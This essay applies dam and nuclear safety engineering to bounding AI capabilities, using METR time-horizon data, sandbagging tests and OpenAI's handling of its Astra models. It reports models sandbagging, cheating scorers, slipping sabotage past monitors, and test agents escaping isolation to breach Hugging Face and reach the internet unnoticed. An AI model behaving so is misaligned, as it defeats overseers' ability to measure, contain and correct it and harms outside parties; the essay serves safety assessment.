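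A cap on a few companies would also leave out much of the world's hardware. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, and that the leading developers together probably used less than half. Even a cap that covered everyone would not limit how much computation users devote to running a model, and it would allow more capability each year as algorithms improved. It would therefore need an expiry date, much as the redefined probable maximum precipitation (PMP) needs a climate period.

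Withholding data is more reliable when the developer keeps the model's parameters private, because the developer can then decide whether users may fine-tune the model and whether it may search the web. Once the parameters are public, the only protection is the cost of restoring the knowledge. In the experiments, that cost was under 100 dollars for small models, assuming the attacker has suitable data and some skill. Maiwald and colleagues conclude that controlling access to the models or the data may be necessary. They found that a model usually needed data from a virus family to become good at predicting that family's proteins, which suggests that guarding a small set of data could work. However, most of the relevant data for viral proteins is already public.

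Restricting access lets a developer keep a dangerous ability for the users who need it. Roland and colleagues trained models to store what they learned about virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a specialised programming language in separate, removable modules. Removing a module took away most of what the model had learned about that subject, about as effectively as filtering the data, and one training run could replace five. They tested whether fine-tuning could restore the ability with only about half a million tokens, and they expect a better-equipped attacker to recover part of it. The complete model still exists on the developer's computers, so a bound on what the public version can do depends on the developer's security and on whether the developer gives the full version to the right people.

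Combining imposed limits helps only if no single attack can defeat them all. O'Brien and colleagues combined filtering with circuit breaking, which is later training that disrupts how a model processes harmful text. The combination resisted some attacks better than either defence alone, and circuit breaking stopped the models from using a supplied paper to answer. But every defence failed when the researchers fine-tuned the models and then supplied the paper. The generators at Fukushima had the same weakness, because one flood could reach nearly all of them.

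An imposed limit deserves trust to the extent that someone other than the developer can measure it and that undoing it would take an attacker more resources than the result is worth. It also needs rechecking after every change to the model or its tools. A company under commercial pressure has reasons to relax its own limits, so a safety case that relies on such a limit should identify who would notice if the company relaxed it.

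### Firm limits and tight limits

The table sorts the limits by how far a safety case could rely on them.

| Limit | Origin | What it bounds | Tightness | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landauer's limit | Found | Operations per joule | About 100 million times current practice | The computer erases information |
| Algorithmic efficiency | Found | Performance per operation | Unknown | No value established |
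| Random secrets | Found | Chance of guessing | Very tight | Nothing about the secret leaks |
| Exhaustive key search | Found | One way of breaking a cipher | Very tight | No shortcut and no quantum computer |
| One pass through a transformer | Found | Tasks done without intermediate steps | Tight for long chains of steps | Nobody feeds the output back in |
| Waiting for experiments | Found | Speed of a project | Tight if the waiting time is known | The same experiments remain necessary |
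| Cap on training compute | Imposed | Physical computation | As chosen, but looser each year | Inspection and coverage |
| Withheld data | Imposed | What the model knows at release | Tight for subjects unlike the rest | No fine-tuning and no retrieval |
| Restricted access | Imposed | What a given user can do | As chosen | Security and choice of users |

The most certain limits on computation are too loose to distinguish a system that could help someone make a weapon from one that could not. Tighter limits apply only to narrow tasks or hold only while people maintain the conditions they depend on. A developer can still use these tighter limits to defend a bound on a particular task, such as recovering a key from encrypted data alone. For broader claims, such as that a model cannot break into computer networks, no known limit provides a bound the way the strength of rock limited ground shaking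 at Yucca Mountain, so most of the evidence has to come from how models perform.

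## Building and checking an AI capability bound by the engineers' steps

Developers who argue that a model cannot do something dangerous mostly do so by listing the ways it could cause serious harm, choosing test tasks that represent the hard parts of each, and reporting that the model did badly on them. In 2024, the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) considered this sufficient because models then lacked the abilities behind the worst risks, such as an irreversible loss of human control. It expected that much more capable models might need different arguments.

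In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) object that AI developers treat a system as safe "because the developer cannot find issues with the system upon deployment". They come from safety assurance, the field that developed safety cases for nuclear plants and aircraft. Aircraft engineers also run tests, but their case for safety includes the decisions they made throughout the design. Feakins and colleagues found that one published inability argument about hacking based its claim that the system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks directly on test evidence, with no explanation of why the evidence justified the claim.

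For a capability bound, that explanation has to get from "the testers did not find the ability" to "the ability is not there".

### What a failed test is worth

A failed test supports an upper bound on capability only if the testers were skilled and had a strong incentive to succeed. AISI makes this point about red teams, the groups that developers ask to attack a system.

Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a model has some dangerous ability, and that the testers would find it with probability d if it were there. After they fail to find it, the chance that the model has it is

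0.2 × (1 − d) / [0.2 × (1 − d) + 0.8]

If d is 0.9, the chance falls to 2.4 percent. If d is 0.5, it falls only to 11 percent, and if d is 0.1, it barely changes, falling to 18 percent. Developers rarely report anything like d, but they could estimate it. A colleague could train several models to hide a known skill, and the testers could count how often they recover it. This estimate would probably be too high, because the testers would know that there was something to look for.

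The starting figure of 20 percent also matters, and for most skills it should not be very low. Karnofsky (2025), in *AI Has Been Surprising for Years*, argues that AI no longer has stable, well-understood limitations. Many prominent claims about what models cannot do have quickly proved false, so for almost anything a person can do, there is a real chance that an AI system will soon do it too.

### The steps carried over

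The table applies the main steps of the rainfall procedure to AI. The mapping is a proposal, and no evaluator has adopted it.

| Engineers' step | Counterpart for AI | Assumption | Test of the assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storm catalogue | The best result anyone has obtained on each kind of task, with the tools and computation used | At least one result came close to the best that current models can do | Leave out the newest results and see whether the bound would have covered them |
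| Storm transposition | Treating one model's result on one task as possible for another model or task | The two cases differ in no way that matters | Predict the scores on unused tasks, then run them |
| Moisture maximization | Scaling the result up for more computation and better elicitation | Gains measured on earlier models apply to this one | Pay a separate team, with a larger budget, to beat the bound |
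| Envelope | A smooth curve above all the scaled results | Ability changes smoothly between the tested tasks | Add tasks in the gaps and look for results above the curve |

### The catalogue

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, has published one of the best-known series of comparable results. It gives models tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and rates each task by how long a skilled person needs for it. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time. In January 2026, *Time Horizon 1.1* enlarged the set from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take a person eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. METR had timed people doing only five of those 31 tasks, and the lengths of the other 26 are estimates.

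This catalogue has gaps, as the storm catalogue does. METR posts new measurements on its page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, and warns there that the page is not a complete record of the most capable models. After its May 2026 update, the page listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among the recent models without a measurement. Unreleased models are a larger gap. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, describes an 11-week study that METR carried out inside Anthropic, and mentions three internal models that were better than any the public had seen. A capability bound built only from public results would therefore have started too low. A developer bounding one of its own models can avoid this problem.

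Results can also be too high, because models sometimes pass a test by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. METR has several people review suspicious runs before it corrects the score. Removing these runs makes sense when measuring how well models do the intended task, but it needs more care when setting a bound, because a model that finds an unexpected way around a scoring program has shown some skill at finding weaknesses in software.

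### Moving a result to another model or task

METR describes a model's chance of success on a task that takes a person time t as

p = 1 / [1 + (t/h)^β]

where h is the 50% horizon and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives an h of 11 hours 59 minutes. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which takes its figures from METR's data file, puts the length at which the same model succeeds 80 percent of the time at about 70 minutes. Together these imply a β of about 0.6, so Opus 4.6 should succeed on about 70 percent of three-hour tasks and 60 percent of six-hour ones.

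The figures for real research at OpenAI are lower. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that by October its agents completed 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35 percent of those that would take four to eight. Weaker models probably don't explain the gap, since OpenAI had newer ones by then. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from such data that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks and that extrapolations from METR's chart badly overstate what AI can do in real work. He may be right, but an overestimate is tolerable when the goal is an upper bound.

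The danger is applying a result from a task that suits models badly to one that suits them well. In the same OpenAI data, agents succeeded 25 percent of the time at writing the code that runs models for users, 35 percent at launching training runs and 79 percent at monitoring them. A tester who had tried only the code-writing tasks would have set the bound for monitoring far too low. METR expects time horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks, so we can infer little about biology or persuasion from a bound based on software tasks.

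Developers may also be tempted to assume a barrier, as Japan's earthquake committee did with its fault segments. Judgment is the obvious candidate now. METR published new results in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

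This weakness plausibly comes from how developers improve models. They rely largely on reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts and works best where a computer can check the answer. That would explain why judgment has improved more slowly than coding, but judgment could still keep improving. Some harmful work also needs little judgment. Hacking is the kind of task models learn fastest, because an intruder can tell at once whether an attack on a computer has worked.

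### Scaling up for computation and elicitation

For AI, the calculation that corresponds to moisture maximization would be

bound = best observed result × computation factor × elicitation factor

In an invented example, a model has a horizon of five hours. On earlier models, ten times the computation per task raised the horizon by 50 percent, and better tools raised it by 30 percent. The scaled horizon is 5 × 1.5 × 1.3, or about 9.8 hours.

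A tester can choose a sensible computation factor by estimating how much computation an attacker could afford. But nobody knows the maximum for elicitation, just as nobody knows the maximum for a storm's updraft. Elicitation depends heavily on the scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools, passes it the task and returns the results of its actions. For example, a model might score 60 percent on a benchmark with a standard scaffold and 95 percent with one that keeps better track of what the model has already done.

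The lower score is the right one for comparing developers if every model gets the same scaffold, but it would be badly misleading as a bound. A tester who had only the standard scaffold might conclude that 40 percent of the benchmark was beyond the model's ability, when at most 5 percent was.

The effect of a new scaffold also varies from model to model. When METR moved to a new scaffold, it ran five models on the same tasks with both the old and the new. GPT-4o's horizon fell from 9.2 minutes to 6.0 with the new scaffold, and o3's fell from 94 minutes to 78. Both models scored significantly higher with the old one. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon rose from 122 minutes to 164, though its scores did not differ significantly. On the enlarged set of tasks, the three models METR compared did about equally well with either scaffold. An elicitation factor therefore depends on the model and the tasks,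 and nobody has a good basis for applying it to the next model.

Multiplying the factors also assumes that they are independent. A better scaffold may let a model use computation it would otherwise waste, in which case improving both raises performance by more than the product of their separate effects. Rainfall estimates have the same flaw when extra moisture strengthens the updraft. Testers can check for this by raising the budget and improving the scaffold together, then plotting performance against the budget. If performance is still rising at the largest budget, they have not found the model's best performance.

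The computation factor also needs a date, since effective compute grows with better algorithms even if the hardware stays the same.

### Drawing a curve above the results

METR's curve passes through the middle of the results, which is appropriate for estimating a typical success rate, while hydrometeorologists draw theirs above all the points. The difference matters because an attacker who can try many times may accept a success rate far below 50 percent.

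METR's formula gives the task length for any success rate p:

t = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

For Opus 4.6, the formula gives a task length of about 480 hours (12 working weeks) at a 10 percent success rate and about 27,000 hours (more than 13 years of full-time work) at 1 percent. Neither figure is credible, because METR's longest tasks take less than 30 hours. Both come almost entirely from the shape of the curve, as did the estimates of the most extreme shaking at Yucca Mountain.

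METR found that the shape of the fitted curve is sensitive to very easy tasks, which don't matter for setting a bound. Opus 4.6 occasionally fails these tasks, which makes the curve shallower. When METR changed all the model's results on tasks under 15 minutes to successes, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better than the real ones. The 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours. With those values, the 10% horizon drops from 480 hours to less than 100.

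An envelope over individual tasks avoids some of this. METR reports that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. Tasks that take a person a similar amount of time evidently differ a great deal in difficulty for a model. An analyst drawing an envelope would take the tasks that GPT-5 could do and ask what they have in common with the dangerous task.

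Smoothing between points also needs evidence. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-estimates the horizons of 26 models on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a person needs. It finds that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the rapid growth since 2024 may have come from models crossing that easy range. If so, projecting the same growth rate over longer tasks would overstate later progress.

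### A back-test on METR's January table

Suppose someone had used METR's January 2026 table to bound the horizon of later models. The strongest model in it, Claude Opus 4.5 from November 2025, had a horizon of 320 minutes, with a 95 percent interval from 170 to 729. According to the table, horizons had doubled every 196 days since 2019, but every 89 days since 2024.

After n days, a horizon h₀ that doubles every T days becomes

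h₀ × 2^(n/T)

Mid-March 2026 was about 112 days after the release of Opus 4.5. Starting from 320 minutes, the slower rate gives 7.9 hours by that date and the faster rate gives 12.8 hours. The table extends the calculation to two other dates, with all values in hours.

| Starting value and doubling time | February 2026 | March 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 320 minutes, 196 days | 7 | 8 | 14 |
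| 320 minutes, 89 days | 10 | 13 | 47 |
| 729 minutes, 196 days | 16 | 18 | 33 |
| 729 minutes, 89 days | 22 | 29 | 108 |
| **What METR measured** | 12 (Opus 4.6) | At least 16 (Claude Mythos Preview) | About 40 (GPT-6 Astra) |

Both projections from 320 minutes failed within about ten weeks, when Opus 4.6 appeared. This is not very surprising, because they started from a central estimate. Only the projection that combined the upper limit with the faster doubling time still clearly held in September.

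The February failure is less certain than it looks in the table. METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 falls from 12 hours to a little over 7 if only METR's private tasks are counted, and one rough correction for errors in the task lengths lowers it to 7.6. Either figure would be close to the lower projection. Metavert gives an interval of 5.3 to 60.6 hours for Opus 4.6, so the horizon could also be far above every projection in the February column.

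In March, METR also corrected a statistical error that had made its curves too shallow and inflated the horizons of recent models. The correction reduced those horizons by up to 20 percent. The horizon for Opus 4.5 is now about 4.9 hours, with an upper limit of 10.4. From the central estimate, the projections for March become 7 hours at the slower rate and 12 at the faster rate. From the upper limit, they become 25 hours at the faster rate and just over 15 at the slower rate, which is slightly below the minimum for Mythos Preview.

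METR's tasks could not have shown the 29-hour bound to be wrong in March, so we cannot tell whether it held. METR calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable with that task set. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, explains that METR needs both tasks a model can do and tasks it cannot, and Opus 4.6 had already solved some of the hardest. METR described even the enlarged set as nearly saturated in its *February 2026 progress report* (2026). Old earthquake magnitude scales similarly levelled off for the largest earthquakes.

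METR's November update added much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information, reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons double roughly every 3.6 months (about 110 days). This is much closer to the faster of the two January rates. The comparison with January is loose, because METR changed the tasks and a working week is a round figure. But the slower central projection and the result differ by a factor of three, which is too much for rounding to explain.

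Expert judgment did not clearly do better. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports an earlier forecast of the longest time horizon of any AI model at the end of 2026, with a median of 24 hours and an 80th percentile of about 40 hours. If the estimate of a working week is right, a model reached roughly the 80th percentile months before that date.

The doubling time also matters more the further ahead the bound reaches. In March, starting from the upper limit instead of the central estimate raised the projection by a factor of 2.3, while choosing the faster rate raised it by a factor of 1.6. By September, the choice of rate changed the projection by a factor of 3.3. A developer with poor data on a model's current ability might still be able to defend a bound for a few weeks, but a year-long bound requires a defensible growth rate.

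### Counting records to test stationarity

A simple count shows whether a process is changing. If n values come independently from the same distribution, each is equally likely to be the largest. The kth value therefore has a 1/k chance of exceeding all those before it, and the expected number of records is

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n

The expected number of records among 100 values is about 5.2, with a standard deviation of 1.9. A rain gauge in a stable climate should therefore show about five records in its first century, including the first year, which is automatically a record.

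AI models set records far more often. METR classes 17 of the 33 models in its first set of measurements as state of the art, meaning each had the longest horizon so far. An unchanging process would produce about four. In the January table, 11 of 14 models are state of the art. An unchanging process would be expected to produce three, and its chance of producing 11 or more is about one in 900,000.

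The 14 models are a biased sample, because METR left out some older ones that had been far from the frontier. The 33 are a fairer test, though METR tends to pick notable models. Even if they were the most notable of 1,000, the whole 1,000 should have set only seven or eight records if AI were not improving. That AI is improving is well known, but the count also shows that a past maximum is a weak bound unless it comes with a growth rate and an expiry date.

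A bound with a growth rate assumes that the rate is steady, and there is evidence against that too. For models released since 2023, METR's January table gives a doubling time of 131 days, with an interval of 107 to 161 that excludes the long-run figure of 196. According to Rodriguez, METR concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80 percent of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI in research. Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind the 80 percent figure, so outsiders largely cannot check it.

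If that attribution is roughly right, each model helps to produce a stronger successor sooner. A warming climate also makes historical data a poor guide, but a great storm does not speed up the warming. To test for such a change, an analyst can fit a trend to older models, measure how far each newer model lies above it, and count how often that distance sets a new record. If the trend is steady, there should be few records.

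### Models that behave differently in tests

An AI model may detect that it is being tested and deliberately do worse, for instance because training has given it a goal that a high score would threaten. Evaluators call this strategic underperformance, or sandbagging. The rainfall and earthquake procedures have no step for dealing with it, because measuring a storm or an earthquake doesn't change its size.

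More testing adds little evidence if a model fails every test for the same hidden reason. A hundred such failures amount to one observation, just as hundreds of dams hit by the same hurricane have been tested by only one storm. If the model is performing at full capability, a hundred failures are roughly a hundred observations.

METR looked for such behaviour in GPT-5 before OpenAI released it in 2025. It used AI to review the model's written reasoning, as *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes. The review helped METR conclude that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming strategically, and uncovered many cases of cheating. OpenAI's answers to an "assurance checklist" also made METR more confident that the results were not misleading. METR expected that extending this approach to more capable models would take considerable work.

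A model's written reasoning is good evidence only while it shows what drives the model's behaviour. One decision that Feakins and colleagues say managers should weigh before development begins is whether to build a model that performs better but reasons in a form people cannot follow. A developer who builds such a model gives up much of the evidence for a capability bound.

Testers can try to catch underperformance from outside as well. They can fine-tune the model on the task and see whether its score jumps after very little training, which would suggest that it already had the skill. They can also compare its test results with its performance in ordinary use, since a model that held back only in tests should do better at real work than its scores predict. The OpenAI figures show the opposite, but that is weak reassurance, because real tasks are messier and the added difficulty could hide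 a good deal of holding back in tests.

AI users look for instructions that get the most out of a model, whereas storms do not search for the weakest dam. A user who finds such instructions can pass them to everyone else. A bound therefore has to cover the best method any user will find before the bound expires, which is a reason to keep testing after release.

### Why a rough bound can still be useful

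Inputs this poor give reason to doubt that anyone should state such a bound. The best argument for stating one is that developers will decide whether to release a model anyway, and without a stated bound they will rely on an impression that nobody else can check. If the stated bound is that no public model will pass a 29-hour horizon before April, provided that horizons double no faster than every 89 days, others know which facts would prove it wrong and when to stop relying on it.

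AI bounds also get tested quickly. A spillway may stand for centuries without facing its design flood, but a model seemed to exceed the central projections in METR's January table after about ten weeks. No dam engineer has ever had a record of how often their bounds failed, but a developer who regularly published AI bounds would soon have one.

The closer a model is to the dangerous level, the more precise the bound has to be. Suppose a harmful task needs ten times a model's measured horizon, and the measurement could be too low by a factor of three. The remaining margin is a factor of 3.3, or 1.7 doublings. New models would cross it in about five months if the horizon doubles every 89 days, or about eleven months if it doubles every 196 days. A developer could defend a release with that margin if it promised to test again in three months. If the harmful task needed only twice the measured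 horizon, the same measurement could not support an inability argument, and the developer would have to rely on safeguards.

The main drawback of a rough bound is false confidence. Feakins and colleagues warn of "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a document that confirms a decision someone has already made. A number with a formula behind it is easily used this way, and the people of Johnstown had a number to support their claim to be a "Flood Free City". A rough bound is worth having only if somebody has agreed in advance to act when one of its conditions fails.

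### A checklist for a reviewer

1. Ask for the bound in one sentence that names the model version, the task, the success rate, the tools, the computation per attempt, the number of attempts and the expiry date.
2. Check that the success rate is low enough to make the task useless to an attacker who can retry. A 50 percent threshold almost never is.
3. Ask which strong results the catalogue leaves out, including those of unreleased models and any runs that the testers discounted as cheating.
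4. For each result that someone has moved from one model or task to another, ask what would make the two differ and who has tested it. Treat a supposed barrier as a guess if past failures are the only evidence for it.
5. Ask how often the testers recovered an ability that a colleague had hidden, and use that rate to work out what their failure to find the dangerous one is worth.
6. Look at performance plotted against spending and against different scaffolds. Reject the bound if performance was still rising at the largest budget.
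7. Compare the bound with the hardest tasks in the test set. If no result on those tasks could have exceeded the bound, the tests do not support it.
8. Recompute the bound from the upper limit of the estimate and the fastest doubling time that the data allow, then check whether the same method would have covered the last few models.
9. Count the records since the developer fitted the trend. Several in quick succession mean that the growth rate is out of date.
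10. Ask for the evidence that the model was trying, and how much of it depends on reasoning that people can read.
11. Find out who can withdraw the bound, what would make them do it, and whether they work for the developer.

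## Designing for a bound that may be exceeded

When dam and nuclear engineers design for the largest credible storm or earthquake, they usually add protection that should limit the harm if the estimate proves too low. Estimates of what an AI system can do are at least as uncertain, so a developer who relies on one needs comparable protection.

### Two levels of performance

Engineers commonly check a dam against two earthquakes. After a moderate one, called the operating basis earthquake, the dam must keep working with only minor damage. After the maximum credible earthquake (MCE), it may be damaged beyond repair but must not release the reservoir. *Evaluation of Earthquake Safety of New and Existing Dams. Trends and Experience* (Studer, 2004) gives typical return periods of 125 to 475 years for the moderate earthquake and 10,000 years for the MCE. Over a century, the chance of shaking stronger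 than the moderate earthquake's is therefore between 19 and 55 percent, and the chance of shaking stronger than the MCE's is about 1 percent.

Engineers disagree about how much the lower level matters. Studer regards it as the owner's business alone. FEMA's *Seismic Loading and Performance Criteria for Design and Evaluation of Dams* (2023), written by an Army Corps of Engineers specialist, objects that a town can lose its drinking water and flood control, and that American rules set no limit on how long the loss may last. The dam that nearly failed in the 1971 San Fernando earthquake never went back into service. Japan's draft guidelines are stricter, requiring that a dam still hold water and be repairable even after the strongest shaking conceivable at the site.

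### Freeboard, spillways and warnings

Freeboard is the height between the water surface and the top of the dam. An earthquake can make an earth dam settle, crack and slump, and the reservoir slosh, so the freeboard has to be larger than all of these effects combined. For new dams in areas of strong shaking, California's regulator typically requires at least 5 feet (1.5 m) plus 5 percent of the dam's height, partly to allow for damage that analysts cannot predict with confidence. A dam 100 m high would need 6.5 m. FEMA gives 1 to 2 percent of the dam's height, or 1 to 2 m, as an example of what existing dams of roughly that height have.

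The margin shrinks if the reservoir is fuller than the designer assumed. Corps guidance combines the earthquake with a water level that the reservoir exceeds half the time. An earthquake at those times could therefore flood the valley even if everyone had followed the guidance. Canadian and Japanese engineers assume a normally full reservoir instead.

Many dams also have an emergency spillway, set higher than the main one, which carries water only in rare floods. Some include a fuse plug, a section of earth bank that washes away once the water reaches a chosen level, so that the overflow leaves where it does the least harm. Oroville's emergency spillway nearly failed the first time water ran over it, which is a reason to distrust any untested backup.

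If all this fails, people downstream need to leave. Dam owners prepare emergency plans with maps of the area that would flood, estimates of how soon the water would arrive, and a list of who must warn whom. These plans work better for floods than for earthquakes. FEMA points out that forecasters can warn of a flood, whereas an earthquake comes without warning and may also disable the emergency services.

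### A tolerable-risk limit

Risk-informed design brings these precautions into one calculation. The Canadian Dam Association, whose guidelines FEMA summarizes, sets a target for the annual probability p of a failure that would kill N people:

p ≤ (1/N) × 10⁻³

If a dam failure would kill 50 people, its annual probability should be no more than 1 in 50,000. The allowed probability falls in proportion to the number of deaths, so the rule allows each dam an average of at most one death in a thousand years, however large the town below it.

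Consider an invented dam with 50 people at risk, designed for the 10,000-year earthquake and the probable maximum flood (PMF). The engineers estimate how often each load occurs and how likely the dam is to fail under it:

| Load | Annual probability | Chance of failure | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shaking between the 1,000-year and 10,000-year levels | 0.0009 | 0.5% | 0.0000045 |
| Shaking above the 10,000-year level | 0.0001 | 20% | 0.0000200 |
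| Flood above the PMF | 0.00001 | 50% | 0.0000050 |
| **Total** | | | **0.0000295** |

The total is about 1 in 34,000, so the dam misses the target. About 85 percent of that risk comes from the second and third rows, which cover loads above the two design values. An engineer who took those values for true maxima would leave out both rows, get 1 in 220,000, and pass the dam easily.

The owner could strengthen the dam until it had only a 10 percent chance of failing in the strongest shaking, which would reduce the total probability of failure to 0.0000195. The owner could instead install a warning system that cut the expected deaths from 50 to 20. This would raise the permitted probability of failure to 0.00005, and the dam would meet the target without modification. Strengthening is safer here because most of the risk comes from earthquakes and people might get no warning.

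Experts have to estimate many of these inputs by judgment, and the chance that the dam fails in shaking it has never undergone is especially uncertain. To do the calculation, they still have to write down what they expect to happen above the design value.

### What regulators required after Fukushima

One flood disabled nearly all of Fukushima Daiichi's generators. Nuclear engineers call this kind of failure a cliff-edge effect, a sudden loss of safety once a load passes some level.

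In 2011 the European Union began "stress tests" of its nuclear plants. Operators had to assume larger and larger earthquakes and floods until an essential safety function failed, report where that happened, and propose ways to make the plant withstand more. The point of failure might be the height at which water runs over a dyke, or the time at which the backup batteries run flat. Finding it is useful even if the estimate of the largest flood is poor. If a plant would fail in a flood only 10 cm above the design level, the operator has a problem whatever the return period.

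In March 2012 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered nuclear plants to prepare for events beyond those they were designed to withstand. Operators had to assume that a whole site had lost its alternating-current power and its normal access to cooling water, whatever the cause. They had to keep the fuel cool first with installed equipment, then with portable pumps and generators, and finally with supplies from elsewhere. The industry set up national depots in Memphis and Phoenix to deliver spare equipment within about a day. France created a similar rapid-response force. Japan had left preparations for severe accidents to the operators, but made them compulsory in 2013.

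The American order started from the loss of power, so it didn't depend on knowing the largest flood. But the backup equipment has to survive whatever caused the loss. In 2019 a divided Commission made the requirement permanent and dropped a staff proposal that the equipment should withstand the larger floods and earthquakes found in newer studies. The general rule requires protection only against the hazards in a plant's original design, and the majority chose to deal with larger ones plant by plant. If a plant only meets the general rule, one flood could disable both the reactor's power supply and the backup.

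### Classifying a model before the evidence is complete

AI developers have begun to take a similar precaution by treating a model as dangerous when they cannot show that it isn't. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two thresholds for dangerous abilities, High and Critical. A model at High needs adequate safeguards before release, and a model at Critical also needs them during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it.

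On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the Critical threshold in cybersecurity (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). A model at this level can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and extended its monitoring to all autonomous uses of the model. On 1 September, it concluded that Astra did meet the threshold (*Path to Astra*, 2026).

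If the company had waited for that conclusion, it would have worked on a Critical model under weaker controls for another 25 days. The precaution proved right here, but a single case is little evidence of how often such alarms would be false. Still, a false alarm would have caused only some delay, which is minor compared with the harm that defines the threshold.

The precaution depends on who applies it. An internal group of OpenAI leaders recommends safeguards, the company's leadership can reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. A company in a hurry might rule out more than its evidence supports.

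A scale with a top level also can't distinguish between models that have reached it, even if their abilities differ greatly. In November OpenAI classed GPT-6.2 Astra as Critical in cybersecurity too, and the commentator thezvi notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI has no higher level to test for. In biology, where the model is still at High, OpenAI has begun to analyse four scenarios to prepare for Critical, which gives it a chance to build the safeguards before a model reaches that level.

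### Protections that do not depend on inability

Once a developer concedes that a model can do something dangerous, its safety case has to depend on safeguards. OpenAI trained Astra to refuse harmful requests, added programs that detect misuse, and monitored the model's reasoning and actions. It limited the most advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers at first. These checks sometimes stop legitimate work, so OpenAI accepted some loss of service, as a dam owner does after the MCE.

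In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5 percent of harmful cyber requests designed to get around its training, compared with 59 percent for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 percent chance of success, an attacker who tried ten times would have a 59 percent chance of succeeding at least once. The other layers are meant to catch what gets through, but they help little if the same attack defeats them all.

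Some of the layers share a weakness, because a model that can hide its reasoning weakens both the capability bound and the safeguards against that bound being wrong. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra can control its written reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol could. Astra broke safety restrictions less often than its predecessor when it wasn't told to evade monitoring. But when testers told it to, it could deliberately underperform without being caught, and it sometimes got sabotage past the company's monitors.

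To stress-test AI safeguards, a developer would assume that the model is somewhat more capable than they believe and check which protections still work. A limit on how many requests a user can make would weaken gradually, while a barrier that holds only because the model cannot find a way through would fail suddenly.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents were supposed to be confined to an isolated environment. According to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, they had been getting into other systems unnoticed for two months. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that the company missed or failed to act on several signs of this.

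The isolation itself relied on an inability argument, because it protected outsiders only while the agents could not get out. It was also one of the test's stated conditions, and if a model can leave the test environment, the testers no longer know what tools and computation it had.

Based on tests it ran afterwards, OpenAI believes the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the attack. If so, the agents did the damage in a setting with weaker safeguards than those products had. A developer's safety case should therefore cover testing and training as well as release.

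Outsiders can check only part of this account. OpenAI limited METR's investigation to the week of the attack and gave the investigators a few days in its offices. METR used AI models to help analyse the agents' records, and its chief scientist told The Indian Express that these models were often swayed by the agents' reasoning. The models doing the analysis were similar to those under investigation, so such a monitor may have the same blind spots as the system it watches.

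### Plans to pause or withdraw

When engineers find a defect in a dam, the owner can lower the reservoir while they investigate. Similarly, a developer can stop a training run, withdraw a model or restrict what it is allowed to do.

IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese account of a policy that OpenAI published on 18 November, reports that on 20 September a model in training got past its network isolation and reached part of the internet. OpenAI halted the training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days. It can now stop further output from its research systems within 35 seconds of an order, and it no longer relies on isolation alone. Stopping output quickly is useful, but only once somebody notices a problem, and the July incident had gone unnoticed for weeks.

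OpenAI also scrapped the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had scored worse than earlier models on tests for deception and for exceeding its instructions. In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) approves of the decision but argues that a private company should not make it. The objection holds even if OpenAI decided well, since another company with the same results could have released its model. A plan to withdraw a model is stronger if it specifies which test result would trigger withdrawal before anyone sees the results, and if someone outside the company can enforce it.

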